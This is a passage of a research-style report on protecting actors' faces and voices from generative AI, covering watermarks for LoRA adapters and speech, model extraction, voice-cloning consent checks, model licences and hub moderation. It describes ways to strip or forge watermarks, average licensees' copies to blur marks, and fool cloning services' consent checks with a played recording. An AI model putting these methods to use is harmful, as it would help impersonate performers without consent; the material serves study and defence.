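Wang and colleagues assume that an attacker has the marked adapter but knows neither the message nor the reader. The reader needs to stay private. *Towards Effective User Attribution for Latent Diffusion Models via Watermark-Informed Blending* (2024) reports that attackers with a leaked reader could replace a mark with a random one without reducing image quality. An agency therefore can't safely give its reader to every website that might want to check uploads.

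The watermark adapter $K$ is just as sensitive. Anyone who has it can subtract $\gamma K$ and recover the unmarked adapter exactly. They can also add it to a different adapter, so that its pictures seem to come from the actor's adapter. An owner could reveal $K$ by accident, for instance by publishing a marked version of an adapter that was already available unmarked, since the difference between the two files is $\gamma K$. Because LoRA-Key reuses the mark, this mistake would expose every adapter the owner had protected with it. *Catch You Everything Everywhere* trains a separate encoder for each subject, partly because a shared one would give attackers a fixed target for removal and forgery.

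Without such a reference copy, separating the mark from the likeness is harder. *LoRAGuard* (2025) reports that a statistical technique failed to separate a watermark adapter from a task adapter because the two overlapped too much. LoRA-Key's projection is meant to reduce overlap between the mark and other adapters. This helps image quality but might also make the mark easier to isolate. Nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

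Nobody seems to have published an attack on LoRA-Key either, but related marks have fared poorly. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When There Is No Decoder*, attacked marks built into Stable Diffusion without access to the owner's decoder and cut the share of bits recovered correctly to 48%, no better than guessing. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cert-LAS*, studied SleeperMark, a mark in the weights that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Random changes to the weights had to reach a size of 0.009 before detection dropped noticeably, but a change of 0.0003 was enough in the most damaging direction. Finding that direction presumably requires knowing how the owner checks for the mark, so this is a worst case. Qi and colleagues propose a mark that provably survives all weight changes up to a certain size, but checking it requires a copy of the suspect model, which an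 actor who has found only a picture won't have.

Much cruder changes can also damage a watermark in a textual inversion. In *Catch You Everything Everywhere*, shrinking the marked word's vector to a quarter of its size cut the share of watermark messages read without error from 97% to 27%, while the pictures' similarity to the subject fell by just over one point.

### When licensees compare their copies

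If every licensee has a different mark, two of them can attack the marks by averaging the weights of their copies. This keeps everything the copies share, including the actor's face, and blurs what differs. Feng and colleagues tried this with two AquaLoRA messages. The watermark reader still returned the right bit at least 96% of the time where the messages agreed, but returned each value about half the time where they disagreed.

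Two random 48-bit messages agree in about 24 places. The averaged copy would match each licensee's message in those places and in about half of the other 24, for a total of roughly 36, too few for an accusation under the 40-bit rule. But with many pictures from the same copy, the agency could see which bits stay fixed and which vary, and look for two licensees whose messages agree in the fixed places and differ in the varying ones. Hardly any other pair would fit. The evidence shrinks as more licensees collude, since five random messages all agree in only about three places. *Robust Retraining-free GAN Fingerprinting via Personalized Normalization* (2023) suggests reserving some bits for codes designed to identify colluders, which leaves fewer for naming licensees.

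In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) try to make the averaged model useless instead. They rearrange some weights, rescale them and flip their signs differently in each copy, without changing what the copy produces. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights. One copy stores 2 and 3, the other stores −2 and −3, and both give 6. Averaging the weights gives 0 and 0, so the output is 0. In one test, averaging two copies raised FID from 23 to 79, where a higher FID means the generated pictures are further from real ones. *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (2025) also reports a sharp drop in quality when users average their copies.

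This defence suits a complete model better than an adapter. Fei and colleagues put their mark in the image decoder, which an attacker can replace if an unmarked one is available. Applying the defence to a LoRA adapter probably wouldn't help. An agency could vary the factors $B$ and $A$ between copies, but colluders could multiply each copy's factors together and average the products, which must stay nearly the same in every copy for the adapter to work with the same base model.

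### From a matching picture to a breach of licence

Suppose the actor finds a campaign poster of her face, and 47 of the 48 watermark bits match the game studio's message. If the false-match test is sound and nobody has forged the mark, the picture came from the studio's copy of the adapter. But the studio may not have made the poster, because a campaign worker could have copied a permitted picture from the game, or a thief could have stolen the adapter file.

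To show a breach, the actor has to compare the poster with the terms of the licence and with what the studio did. If the picture appears in the finished game, the studio has a good explanation and her complaint is probably with the campaign. If it doesn't appear in anything the studio released, either the studio used the adapter for something else or the file leaked, and the contract can make the studio answerable for both. The comparison would be much easier if the studio had to keep a log of the pictures it generated.

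The studio may still be responsible for a picture that has no watermark, because someone there could have removed the watermark or trained a new adapter on pictures generated by the licensed one. Some watermarks, however, are designed to carry over to adapters trained this way.

The agency could also tie the mark more closely to the licence terms by issuing separate copies for separate uses. If the studio has one copy for the game and another for trailers, a trailer with the game copy's mark suggests that someone used the wrong one. In case the studio averages its two copies, the agency can give them messages that agree in 40 places and differ in eight. The averaged copy would match each message in about 44 places, so the agency could still identify the studio, though not which use it had paid for.

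## LambdaMark and copies trained on a licensed model's outputs

Every output of a licensed likeness model is a sample of the actor's face or voice, so anyone who buys the finished game can use those samples to train a new model. The filters, edits and keys that restricted the original model don't restrict the copy. LoRAShield acknowledges this weakness in its own method.

Companies that sell access to other kinds of models also worry about extraction, but their models are usually harder to copy. A copy of a medical classifier is useful only if it gives the right answers for a wide range of patients, so the copier has to send the original many queries, which its operator may notice. Someone copying an actor's model only has to reproduce her likeness, and may never query the licensed service because the studio publishes the outputs.

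### Copying an adapter through a hosted service

*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well an outsider can copy a LoRA adapter by querying a service that hosts it. The adapters label images rather than generate them, so the results are only indirect evidence about likenesses. Each of the five models recognised one kind of thing, such as bird species or flowers. The attacker knew the category names but had none of the original training pictures, so it made substitutes with an image generator. It then asked the hosted model to label up to 10,000 of them and trained its own adapter using those labels.

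The best version of the attack produced copies with 83% to 97% of the original's accuracy when the attacker started from the same base model as the service, and 49% to 76% when the attacker started from a different one. The detailed results show that the top figure didn't hold across base models, although the abstract reads as though it did. A company that hosts a classifier can therefore make copying harder by keeping its base model secret.

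That would help an actor much less. In StolenLoRA, the attacker supplies the pictures and gets back only labels, or a probability for each label. Someone who copies a likeness gets finished pictures or speech. People normally train likeness adapters on this kind of material, and it works with many base models.

Wang and colleagues also tried a defence in which the service chose at random, for each request, between two accurate adapters trained to give different probabilities. On the bird model, this cut the accuracy of copies made with an older attack from 71% to 21%, but the best version of StolenLoRA lost only about 10 points. The defence is flawed for a likeness because both adapters' pictures would have to look like the actor, so a copy trained on a mixture of them would look like her too.

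### Consent checks at voice-cloning companies

A copier may not need to train a model, because several companies will clone a voice from an uploaded clip. The main obstacle is then the company's check that the speaker has agreed. In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a test of products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. It concluded that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

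Those four were ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that testers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee, and that these services asked them only to tick a box or make a similar statement confirming their right to clone the voice. Resemble AI required a live recording, but according to NBC Miami the testers got past this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript's check, the best of the six, required the speaker to record a particular consent statement, but a clone made with another service could read it out.

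The companies may have changed their checks since then, and the test doesn't show whether they would have recognised a famous voice. But someone can take a clip that one service rejects to another with weaker checks, and people who run free cloning software at home face no checks. An actor therefore also needs a way to recognise a copy after somebody has made it.

### Watermarks that pass into a new model

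A watermark is radioactive if it appears in the outputs of another model trained on watermarked material. If every line in the game had such a mark, a voice model trained on the game's dialogue would produce the mark too. The actor's agency could then detect it in a recording of that model's speech, without access to the model.

Most watermarks aren't designed to carry over to a new model trained on marked outputs. Their developers make them as faint as possible, and the new model can learn to produce good pictures or speech without reproducing a faint pattern. Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, tested which image watermarks do carry over. They trained or fine-tuned a second model on marked pictures from a first one and looked for the mark in the second model's output. They set the detector to flag 1%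 of unmarked pictures, so a detection rate of 1% means that no detectable watermark remained.

| Type of both models | Watermark | Detected in first model's pictures | Detected in second model's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion on pixels | Recipe | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Latent diffusion (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | Stable Signature, PRC or Tree-Ring | 100% | 1% |
| Autoregressive | WIAR | 90–97% | 29–38% |

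A latent diffusion model did not pick up the mark even after 800 rounds of training on a single marked picture. This result matters most to the actor because Stable Diffusion, the usual base for likeness adapters in experiments so far, is a latent diffusion model.

Meintz and colleagues give two reasons why marks were lost. First, Stable Diffusion compresses pictures into latents, which removes some marks. Recipe disappeared just from passing a marked picture through the encoder and decoder. Second, the other three marks survived that step, so the denoising training that followed must have removed them. Tree-Ring passed from a latent diffusion model to one that works on pixels, which supports this explanation.

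WIAR, the researchers' own watermark, works differently. An autoregressive image model builds a picture from a sequence of codes, much as a language model builds text from words. At each step WIAR divides the possible codes into two lists and makes those on the favoured list slightly more likely. The detector converts a suspect picture back into codes and counts the favoured ones:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

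Here $g$ is the number of favoured codes in the picture, $T$ is the total number of codes in it and $\gamma$ is the share of all codes that are on the favoured list. If half of all codes are favoured, an unmarked picture with 680 codes should contain about 340 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of 13. A count of 393 or more gives a $z$ above 4, which would be very unlikely by chance. The mark passed between models of the same design, but in a further test it did not pass from one autoregressive design to another.

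Some of the same researchers soon found a mark that does pass into latent diffusion models. Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025), in *BitMark for Infinity*, applied the counting method to an image generator called Infinity, which builds each code bit by bit. When they converted Infinity's pictures back into codes, only 2.4% of the codes matched the originals, but 77% of the bits did, so they put the mark in patterns of bits. After they retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 1,000 marked pictures, their detector flagged 98.9% of its output, again at a false-positive rate of 1%. They attribute the transfer to BitMark's slight changes to both the fine detail and the larger features of a picture.

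BitMark shows that latent diffusion doesn't erase every watermark, but an actor whose likeness is in a Stable Diffusion adapter can't simply add this one, because a different model, Infinity, inserts it while generating the picture. The test also differs from the likely attack on her, because Kerner and colleagues retrained a whole model on 1,000 general scenes, while somebody copying a face would probably train a small adapter on a few portraits.

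Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) did test faces in *HMARK*. Their method marks every picture by adding the same small shift to its representation in the deepest layer of a diffusion model. That layer represents broad features, so the mark can slightly alter a person's apparent age or make-up. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for a face generator on marked pictures. The detector then distinguished the adapted generator's output from unmarked pictures with 98.6% accuracy. It recovered 95% of the bits in an 8-bit message, but only 69% in a 32-bit message. However, the generator worked on pixels, and the researchers say that latent diffusion may require additional training, so *HMARK* largely doesn't address the negative result for Stable Diffusion.

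The most useful LambdaMark experiment may be a control. The researchers retrained the face generator on the same pictures without the mark, and the detector wrongly flagged 6.1% of its output, compared with about 2.9% for a generator that had not been retrained. Retraining can apparently make a model's output look slightly more like marked material even when the training pictures had no mark, so a fair test should include this control.

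### How LambdaMark marks a voice

Three of HMARK's four developers also worked on LambdaMark, a mark for speech (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers a voice actor who marks her recordings before releasing them. If she later hears a suspicious clip, she can check it for the mark without knowing which model produced it or how that model was trained.

LambdaMark starts with Dasheng, an existing audio model that converts a recording into 25 frames per second, each a list of 768 numbers. These numbers describe features such as the sounds of the words, the rhythm and the timbre, and don't record the exact waveform. A small neural network turns a 32-bit message $m$ into a direction $f(m)$ of length one. LambdaMark then shifts every frame $z_t$ of the recording by the same amount:

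$$z'_t = z_t + \alpha \lVert z \rVert f(m)$$

Here $\lVert z \rVert$ is the average length of the recording's frames, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the mark, which the system learns during training but can't raise above a fixed limit. A vocoder, a program that turns such representations into sound, then produces the marked recording.

The detector converts a suspect recording back into Dasheng's frames and averages them over time. Speech changes from frame to frame, so much of it cancels out, while the shift stays the same. Suppose one of the 768 numbers is 1, 3 and −4 in three successive frames, which average to 0. Adding a shift of 0.5 to each value raises the average to 0.5, even though the shift is small compared with the original values. The average of a real recording also contains the speaker's usual timbre, and a second small network learns to separate that from the message.

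The direction of the shift depends only on the message, so it is the same in every recording with that message. A new model that learns to imitate the recordings can learn the shift as though it were part of the voice. Many older audio watermarks instead sit under the loudest parts of each recording, where listeners are least likely to notice them, so their shape varies from one recording to the next.

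The drawback is that the vocoder recreates the actor's entire performance. Li and colleagues compared LambdaMark with AudioSeal, an older watermark that adds a faint signal to the original sound. Rating software gave LambdaMark's recordings slightly higher scores for naturalness (4.66 against 4.49) but lower scores for similarity to the originals (4.44 against 4.94). An actor or director who has spent a day on the delivery of a line might care more about similarity, and would probably want to hear the marked version before approving it.

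The mark is very reliable in ordinary conditions. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, the detector made no mistakes on undamaged recordings and recovered 99.75% of the bits. Averaged over undamaged recordings and eleven kinds of distortion, such as echo and background noise, its accuracy was 99.9% and it recovered 97.9% of the bits. On VCTK, a collection of recordings by speakers with many accents that was not used to train LambdaMark, accuracy averaged 99.9% and bit recovery averaged 95.1%.

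### Results after retraining

Li and colleagues retrained three models on marked speech. YourTTS converts text to speech, AudioLDM2 generates sound from a written description using latent diffusion, and SemanticVocoder turns representations like Dasheng's into sound. They trained each model on 2,500 marked recordings, then ran the detector on 100 new clips from it. The table gives the results for VCTK, along with those for AudioMarkNet, an earlier radioactive watermark for speech. A detection accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

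| Retrained model | Kind of retraining | LambdaMark: detection accuracy | LambdaMark: bits recovered | AudioMarkNet: detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | Full | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| SemanticVocoder | Full | 100% | 97% | 50% |
| SemanticVocoder | LoRA | 100% | 94% | 50% |
| AudioLDM2 | Full | 98% | 81% | 50% |
| AudioLDM2 | LoRA | 91.5% | 70% | 50% |

The perfect detection scores for SemanticVocoder are the least surprising, because LambdaMark uses the same vocoder to produce its marked recordings. AudioLDM2 is a harder test, since latent diffusion erased most of the image watermarks. The mark survived in AudioLDM2 too, but it was weakest with LoRA, which somebody copying a voice on a home computer would probably use.

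At 70% recovery, about 22 of the 32 bits match, and a random message would match that many about one time in 40. A single clip from such a copy can therefore show that the model learned from marked speech, but can't reliably identify which licensee's recordings were used. Several clips would give better evidence, unless the copy gets the same bits wrong every time.

A model can pick up the mark from only 100 marked recordings. With 100 LibriSpeech recordings and full retraining, detection accuracy was 99.5% for YourTTS and 100% for SemanticVocoder. It was 79.5% for AudioLDM2, because the detector missed 41 of the 100 clips it should have flagged, but using 500 recordings raised accuracy to 98%. A large speaking role in a game could easily supply 500 lines.

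However, Li and colleagues did not test zero-shot cloning, now the easiest way to copy a voice, so it is unclear whether LambdaMark's shift would survive it.

The mark also transfers less well to models that represent speech as discrete codes, because rounding to the nearest code can remove a small shift. In a test with one such model, Spark-TTS, the detector recovered only 74% of the bits, even after the researchers strengthened the mark, which can reduce sound quality. Recent cloning systems such as Qwen3-TTS also use discrete codes, so this weakness could affect much of the software an actor should worry about.

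The false-positive results also need a better control. In most of these tests the detector never flagged an unmarked clip, but the unmarked clips came from models that had not been retrained on the marked recordings. The HMARK experiment is a reason to also test models retrained on *unmarked* recordings of the same speakers. Without that test, it's hard to know how often LambdaMark would implicate someone who had trained a model on an actor's old interviews and used no audio from the game.

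### Two earlier marks for speech

AudioMarkNet was designed for YourTTS and trained on 11 speakers from VCTK. Under those conditions it beat LambdaMark, with every bit recovered after retraining, but it failed completely on the other two models. These figures come from Li and colleagues, who have a competing method to promote. A mark tailored to particular speakers might suit a studio with one very valuable voice, but it would be a poor way to protect a union's whole membership.

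Timbre Watermarking is older and more general. In *Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeat the message in the frequencies of the whole recording and average over time to read it, much as LambdaMark does in Dasheng's representation. During training, they also applied operations common to many cloning systems, such as changing the volume scale and rebuilding the waveform, to the marked speech before the detector tried to read it. They report that the mark worked against three real cloning tools, PaddleSpeech, Voice-Cloning-App and so-vits-svc.

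Li and colleagues call LambdaMark the first generic radioactive watermark and list Timbre Watermarking among the methods that aren't radioactive. That is hard to reconcile with what Liu and colleagues report, since they built Timbre Watermarking to survive in cloned speech. The LambdaMark experiments don't include Timbre Watermarking, so they can't show how much LambdaMark improves on it.

### Attempts to remove the mark

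Somebody who suspects a mark may try to remove it from the recordings. Li and colleagues tested four treatments on LambdaMark, AudioSeal and WavMark, another watermark added to the original sound. These are the results for LibriSpeech:

| Treatment | LambdaMark: detection accuracy | LambdaMark: bits recovered | AudioSeal: detection accuracy | WavMark: detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compression (MP3, OGG, Opus) | 87.5% | 85% | 51% | 62.5% |
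| EnCodec, a neural compressor | 85% | 54% | 56.5% | 50% |
| AudioSquareAttack | 95.5% | 94% | 61.5% | 52% |
| HarmonicAttack | 98.5% | 86% | 50% | 64.5% |

LambdaMark did far better than its rivals. After processing with EnCodec, though, its detector still found the mark in 70% of the marked recordings but read only 54% of the message bits correctly, which is close to guessing. The agency could tell that a clip came from marked speech but not which licensee had received it. On VCTK, AudioMarkNet withstood ordinary compression well but failed against the other three treatments.

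AudioSquareAttack searches for small disturbances that make the detector fail. HarmonicAttack, which comes from the same team as LambdaMark, trains a network on pairs of marked and unmarked recordings to remove the mark, without access to the detector. It exploits the fact that older methods tend to hide the mark under loud sounds. LambdaMark doesn't hide its mark there, so its resistance to HarmonicAttack is encouraging but not very surprising.

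LambdaMark shifts every recording with the same message in the same direction. This helps a new model learn the mark, but it might also help an attacker estimate the shift and target it. Li and colleagues did not test such an adaptive attack.

The experiments also included removal attacks on speech from the retrained models. The lowest detection accuracy for VCTK was 85.5%, after HarmonicAttack was applied to speech from AudioLDM2 with a LoRA adapter. But a careful copier would probably try to remove the watermark from the recordings before training on them. The experiments did not test this sequence, which is the most realistic one. They applied removal attacks to the recordings and to the retrained models' output, but never trained a model on the attacked recordings.

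### Using the mark to enforce a licence

LambdaMark adds its mark in a separate step, after the speech is recorded or generated. A hosted service could mark every line before delivery, but a studio that had downloaded the model's weights could skip that step unless the mark were built into the model, as it is in LoRA-Key for images.

The experiments all used clean recordings of people reading and trained directly on those files. None copied a voice from a live licensed service or a finished game. Game dialogue may come with music, gunfire and effects that make a character sound like a robot, and the copier would have to remove these or train on them. Either could weaken the mark.

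The method protects a famous actor less well, because years of unmarked interviews and films are already public. A copy trained only on those has no mark, so the absence of a mark doesn't prove that a clip is genuine. Mixing them with marked lines from the game might weaken the mark, but Li and colleagues varied only the number of marked recordings and didn't mix in unmarked ones. The method is better suited to a newcomer, or to an actor who invents a new voice for one character.

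If the agency finds the mark, it has evidence that somebody trained a model on the game's dialogue, but anyone who bought the game could have done that. To narrow it down, the agency could put one message in the lines the studio releases and another in the lines the studio keeps private. A copy with the second message would point to the studio or to a leak from it, provided enough of the message's bits survived.

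All of this happens after somebody has made the copy, and usually after they have used it. By the time the actor hears a fake endorsement, thousands of people may have heard it too, and a victim of a phone scam has already sent the money. The mark could help sooner if cloning companies checked each uploaded clip and refused marked ones unless the owner had given permission. The detector works best on undamaged recordings, so this would be a much better safeguard than asking users to tick a consent box. The agency could keep the detector secret, as with LoRA-Key's reader, by running it on its own server and having the companies send clips there. People who clone voices on their own computers would have no reason to send their clips for checking.

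## Use-restricted licences on public model hubs

Stable Diffusion, the base model in most of the image experiments so far, has a licence that forbids certain uses. Anyone can download the model, and people have shared tens of thousands of adapters for it and similar models on the model hubs Civitai and Hugging Face. The licence is therefore a large test of whether written limits can control how strangers use a model they have downloaded.

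### What the licence forbids

The licence for Stable Diffusion 2 forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", or to spread "verifiably false information" in order to harm people. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) quotes these terms and another against exploiting vulnerable groups. An earlier Stable Diffusion licence also forbids using the model for medical advice.

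Anyone who passes on Stable Diffusion, or a model derived from it, must include the licence's use restrictions in their own terms and tell recipients about them. If a hobbyist merges an actor's adapter into the base model and uploads the result, every later user is supposed to receive the same restrictions. The licence defines derivatives broadly, so it probably also covers separate LoRA adapter files, even though they contain none of the base weights.

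These terms protect the actor only when a use of her face also breaks a broader rule, such as a ban on defamation or harassment. An unlicensed perfume advertisement showing her face doesn't obviously do either. The licence is also an agreement between the developer and the user, so the developer would normally have to enforce it. Henderson and Lemley noted that the terms of open image models almost universally prohibited non-consensual intimate images, yet no developer had sued any of the many people who made them.

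### Whether anyone owns the weights

A conventional open-source licence relies on copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, and the licence grants permission on conditions. Someone who breaks the conditions loses the permission, no matter where they got the file. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that this mechanism probably fails for AI models because nobody owns a copyright in the weights.

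Henderson and Lemley give two main reasons to doubt that copyright protects model weights. The first is that copyright requires a human author, and training software sets the individual weights automatically. The developer chooses the data and the training method, but Henderson and Lemley think training involves no more direct authorship than prompting an image model, and the US Copyright Office already treats a person who does that much like a customer instructing an artist. The second is that US law excludes procedures and methods of operation from copyright, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

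No human writes or reads model weights or object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, yet courts protect object code. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two because object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original.

A developer could look for copyright in parts of the package other than the weights. The code that runs the model may qualify, but users can switch to other software that reads the same weights. A training set might qualify as a creative selection, though downloading everything available involves little creativity. An adapter is a slightly better candidate than a base model because someone may have carefully chosen, say, twenty photographs to train it. Even so, copyright in that selection wouldn't normally extend to a file of numbers that doesn't resemble it, unless the adapter could reproduce the photographs.

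No court seems to have settled whether copyright protects model weights. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, calls them "neither expressive works nor discrete inventions", which would leave them outside both copyright and patent law.

### Contracts and people who never agreed

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. If one user accepts the licence, downloads the model and uploads a copy elsewhere with no terms attached, a second user who downloads that copy has not agreed to any terms. Henderson and Lemley note that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences. They also reproduce a Hugging Face page where Stability AI let visitors use one of its own image models without linking to any terms.

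Even the first user may have a defence. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and these can include claims for breach of a contract that restricts copying of uncopyrightable material. American courts disagree about how broadly this rule applies. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the least likely to survive it. A ban on impersonating real people is more likely to survive, because it protects privacy and publicity, which copyright doesn't cover.

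By 2025, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a licence's use restrictions. Companies with hosted models had suspended some accounts. Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama language model, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests. The San Francisco City Attorney sued website operators under state law for using modified open models to make non-consensual intimate images, but the case didn't depend on the developer's licence.

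The actor is in a stronger legal position than the developer. Her right of publicity doesn't depend on copyright in the weights or on anyone's agreement, so she could sue the second user if she could find him.

### Proposals for better enforcement

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures and courts prohibit harmful uses directly than rely on licences, so that the rules apply to everyone and come from a public process. They worry that a doctrine strong enough to let courts enforce a licence's ban on harassment would also let them enforce bans on competition and safety research. They would still welcome the enforcement of some narrow responsible-use terms, and they think courts are most likely to uphold very specific terms that have little to do with copying.

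They are particularly doubtful about laws that use licences as a safety measure. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to put hidden marks in generated content and to bind licensees by contract to keep the marking function working. A developer who learns that a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revocation has little effect if the licensee can lawfully use the weights without a licence, although the Act also requires the licensee to stop.

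Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, propose that the law void AI companies' problematic terms and penalise companies for accumulating unenforceable ones. If lawmakers adopted this, a developer would have a reason to drop a restriction it couldn't enforce, even if it did some good.

Unenforceable terms can do some good because people often keep promises that no court would make them keep. Henderson and Lemley cite research to that effect and add that companies may obey a doubtful term to avoid an expensive lawsuit. A game studio with a legal department will probably respect the Stable Diffusion licence, but an anonymous user making sexual images of the actor has much less reason to.

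### Breaking a lock on something nobody owns

A publisher might add a technical lock and hope that the law punishes anyone who removes it. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act bans getting around a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as a password or encryption. For measures that restrict copying or other uses of a work, it bans only making and supplying tools to get around them. Both rules protect copyrighted works, so they may not cover a lock on model weights if the weights are not protected by copyright.

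The Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that bypassing a model's guardrails, or fine-tuning a model in a way that avoids them, is not circumvention under section 1201. This fairly clearly applies to removing a restriction trained into a downloadable model. Retraining an adapter to undo LoRAShield's edit, for example, is much the same, because the user already has the whole file and the edit never restricted access to it.

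An encrypted adapter is a harder case because encryption is the kind of access control Congress had in mind. But if the file contains only uncopyrightable numbers, breaking the encryption gives access to nothing the section protects. A publisher could encrypt copyrighted software together with the weights and argue that breaking the encryption also gives access to the software. That argument is plausible, though a court might regard the software as a pretext.

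The publisher could also argue that the model has memorised copyrighted pictures and that the lock protects them. Henderson and Lemley think AI companies will avoid this argument because it would help the artists and authors who are suing them for copying. An actor's agency that owned the training photographs wouldn't have that problem, but it would have to show that the adapter stores them, and an adapter can learn a face without storing any particular picture.

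Anti-hacking law is no more promising. Henderson and Lemley conclude that a developer would have no claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against a user who removes a model's filter for sexual images and then makes intimate images of someone without consent. They reason that the Supreme Court held in 2021 that misusing something you may lawfully access doesn't violate the Act.

### Civitai's ban and the copies that survived it

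A hub can refuse to host weights it doesn't own, but for several years the main hubs refused very little. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute, counted almost 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026), by Qiu, Fang and colleagues, cites a separate study of 221,304 items on Civitai, which found that 33,804, about 15%, were flagged as depicting real people.

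On May 22, 2025, Civitai announced that it would remove all models of real people. The announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), covers both celebrities and private individuals, "regardless of context or rating". Civitai said it had to finish the removal that week to continue talks with specialist payment companies. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that another hub, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure.

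The payment companies had leverage that Stability AI's lawyers lacked, because Civitai needed to charge its customers. The new rule was also much easier to apply than the licence. A moderator still has the difficult task of deciding whether a model depicts a real person, but doesn't have to predict what each downloader will do with it. However, the rule blocks models meant for uses the licence permits. A performer who wanted fans to have an adapter of her face for harmless pictures would apparently have to publish it elsewhere.

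Users had time to copy models before Civitai deleted them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised archiving effort in which users moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. That number is equal to about a seventh of the Oxford count, and it excludes private copies and smaller sites. The ban probably reduced casual misuse, because until then anyone could search the largest hub and find a ready-made model of almost any celebrity, but it could not remove files that people had already downloaded.

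Hugging Face still had a serious problem with non-consensual deepfakes more than a year later. *Hugging Face Reportedly Plagued With AI Models Generating Adult Deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reported in July that researchers had found most of the site's models would generate them. The finding presumably describes a selection of image models. It can't apply to the whole site, because huge numbers of the models there don't produce images. Qiu and colleagues (2026) described moderation on the hubs as relying heavily on the descriptions, tags and sample pictures that uploaders provide.

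### Screening an adapter without making a picture

An uploader can hide an adapter's purpose by describing it as something else. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions and technical data of 63,288 image adapters from a large hub. Only 21% came with detailed training records, which uploaders can also falsify.

A moderator could load each adapter and inspect the images it generates, but this is slow, and the prompt needed to produce the prohibited content may be secret. Testing for child sexual abuse material this way may also be a crime, since the law in the United States and elsewhere forbids even attempting to generate it. In 2026, two research groups published methods that avoid these problems. Both groups aimed to find adapters made for such material, but their methods can also look for other kinds of content.

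Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, run the model without finishing a picture. They add the adapter to its base model, feed in random noise with no prompt, and record the activity in a chosen layer at each denoising step. They then average the records:

$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{mT} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t(D, \nu_j)$$

Here $D$ is the adapter's change to the weights, $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ noise samples, $T$ is the number of steps, and $H_t$ is the layer's activity at step $t$. A simple classifier, trained on labelled adapters, predicts the kind of training material from the averages. The software never converts the result into an image.

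Instead of using the noise method, a classifier can take an adapter's weights as input. On about 1,000 adapters from Civitai, half of them trained on adult sexual content, the two approaches did about equally well at first, with AUROC scores of 0.924 for the noise method and 0.920 for the weights. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful adapter above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

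But the weight-based classifier was largely measuring how much each adapter changed the base model. People who make sexual adapters tend to use higher ranks and learning rates, which produce larger changes. When Suriyakumar and colleagues rescaled the test adapters to remove this difference, the classifier's score fell to 0.832, while the noise method's score rose slightly, to 0.943.

Authorised organisations gave the researchers controlled access to adapters made to generate child sexual abuse material: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for its larger successor SDXL and 74 for FLUX, a newer model. The noise method flagged all of them. It also wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and about 4% for FLUX, where computing and security constraints limited the test to four noise samples per adapter.

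These results are very good, but they come from small samples. Catching 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 85%. If users uploaded 200,000 harmless adapters to a hub in a month, a 1% error rate would mean 2,000 false alarms and a 4% rate would mean 8,000. Staff couldn't lawfully settle the doubtful cases by generating the pictures.

### Reading the direction of the change

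Africa and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, don't run the model at all. They start from a simplified picture of what an adapter does to one layer. With the layer's input $x$ written as a column,

$$D = \gamma\, w a^{\top}, \qquad Dx = \gamma\,(a \cdot x)\, w$$

The vector $a$ determines which inputs activate the adapter, $w$ is what the adapter then adds to the picture, and $\gamma$ is its strength. The method recovers the direction of $w$ using singular value decomposition, the technique that LoRAShield uses to compress its edits. Suppose $w = (3, 4)$ and $a = (1, 0)$. Then

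$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

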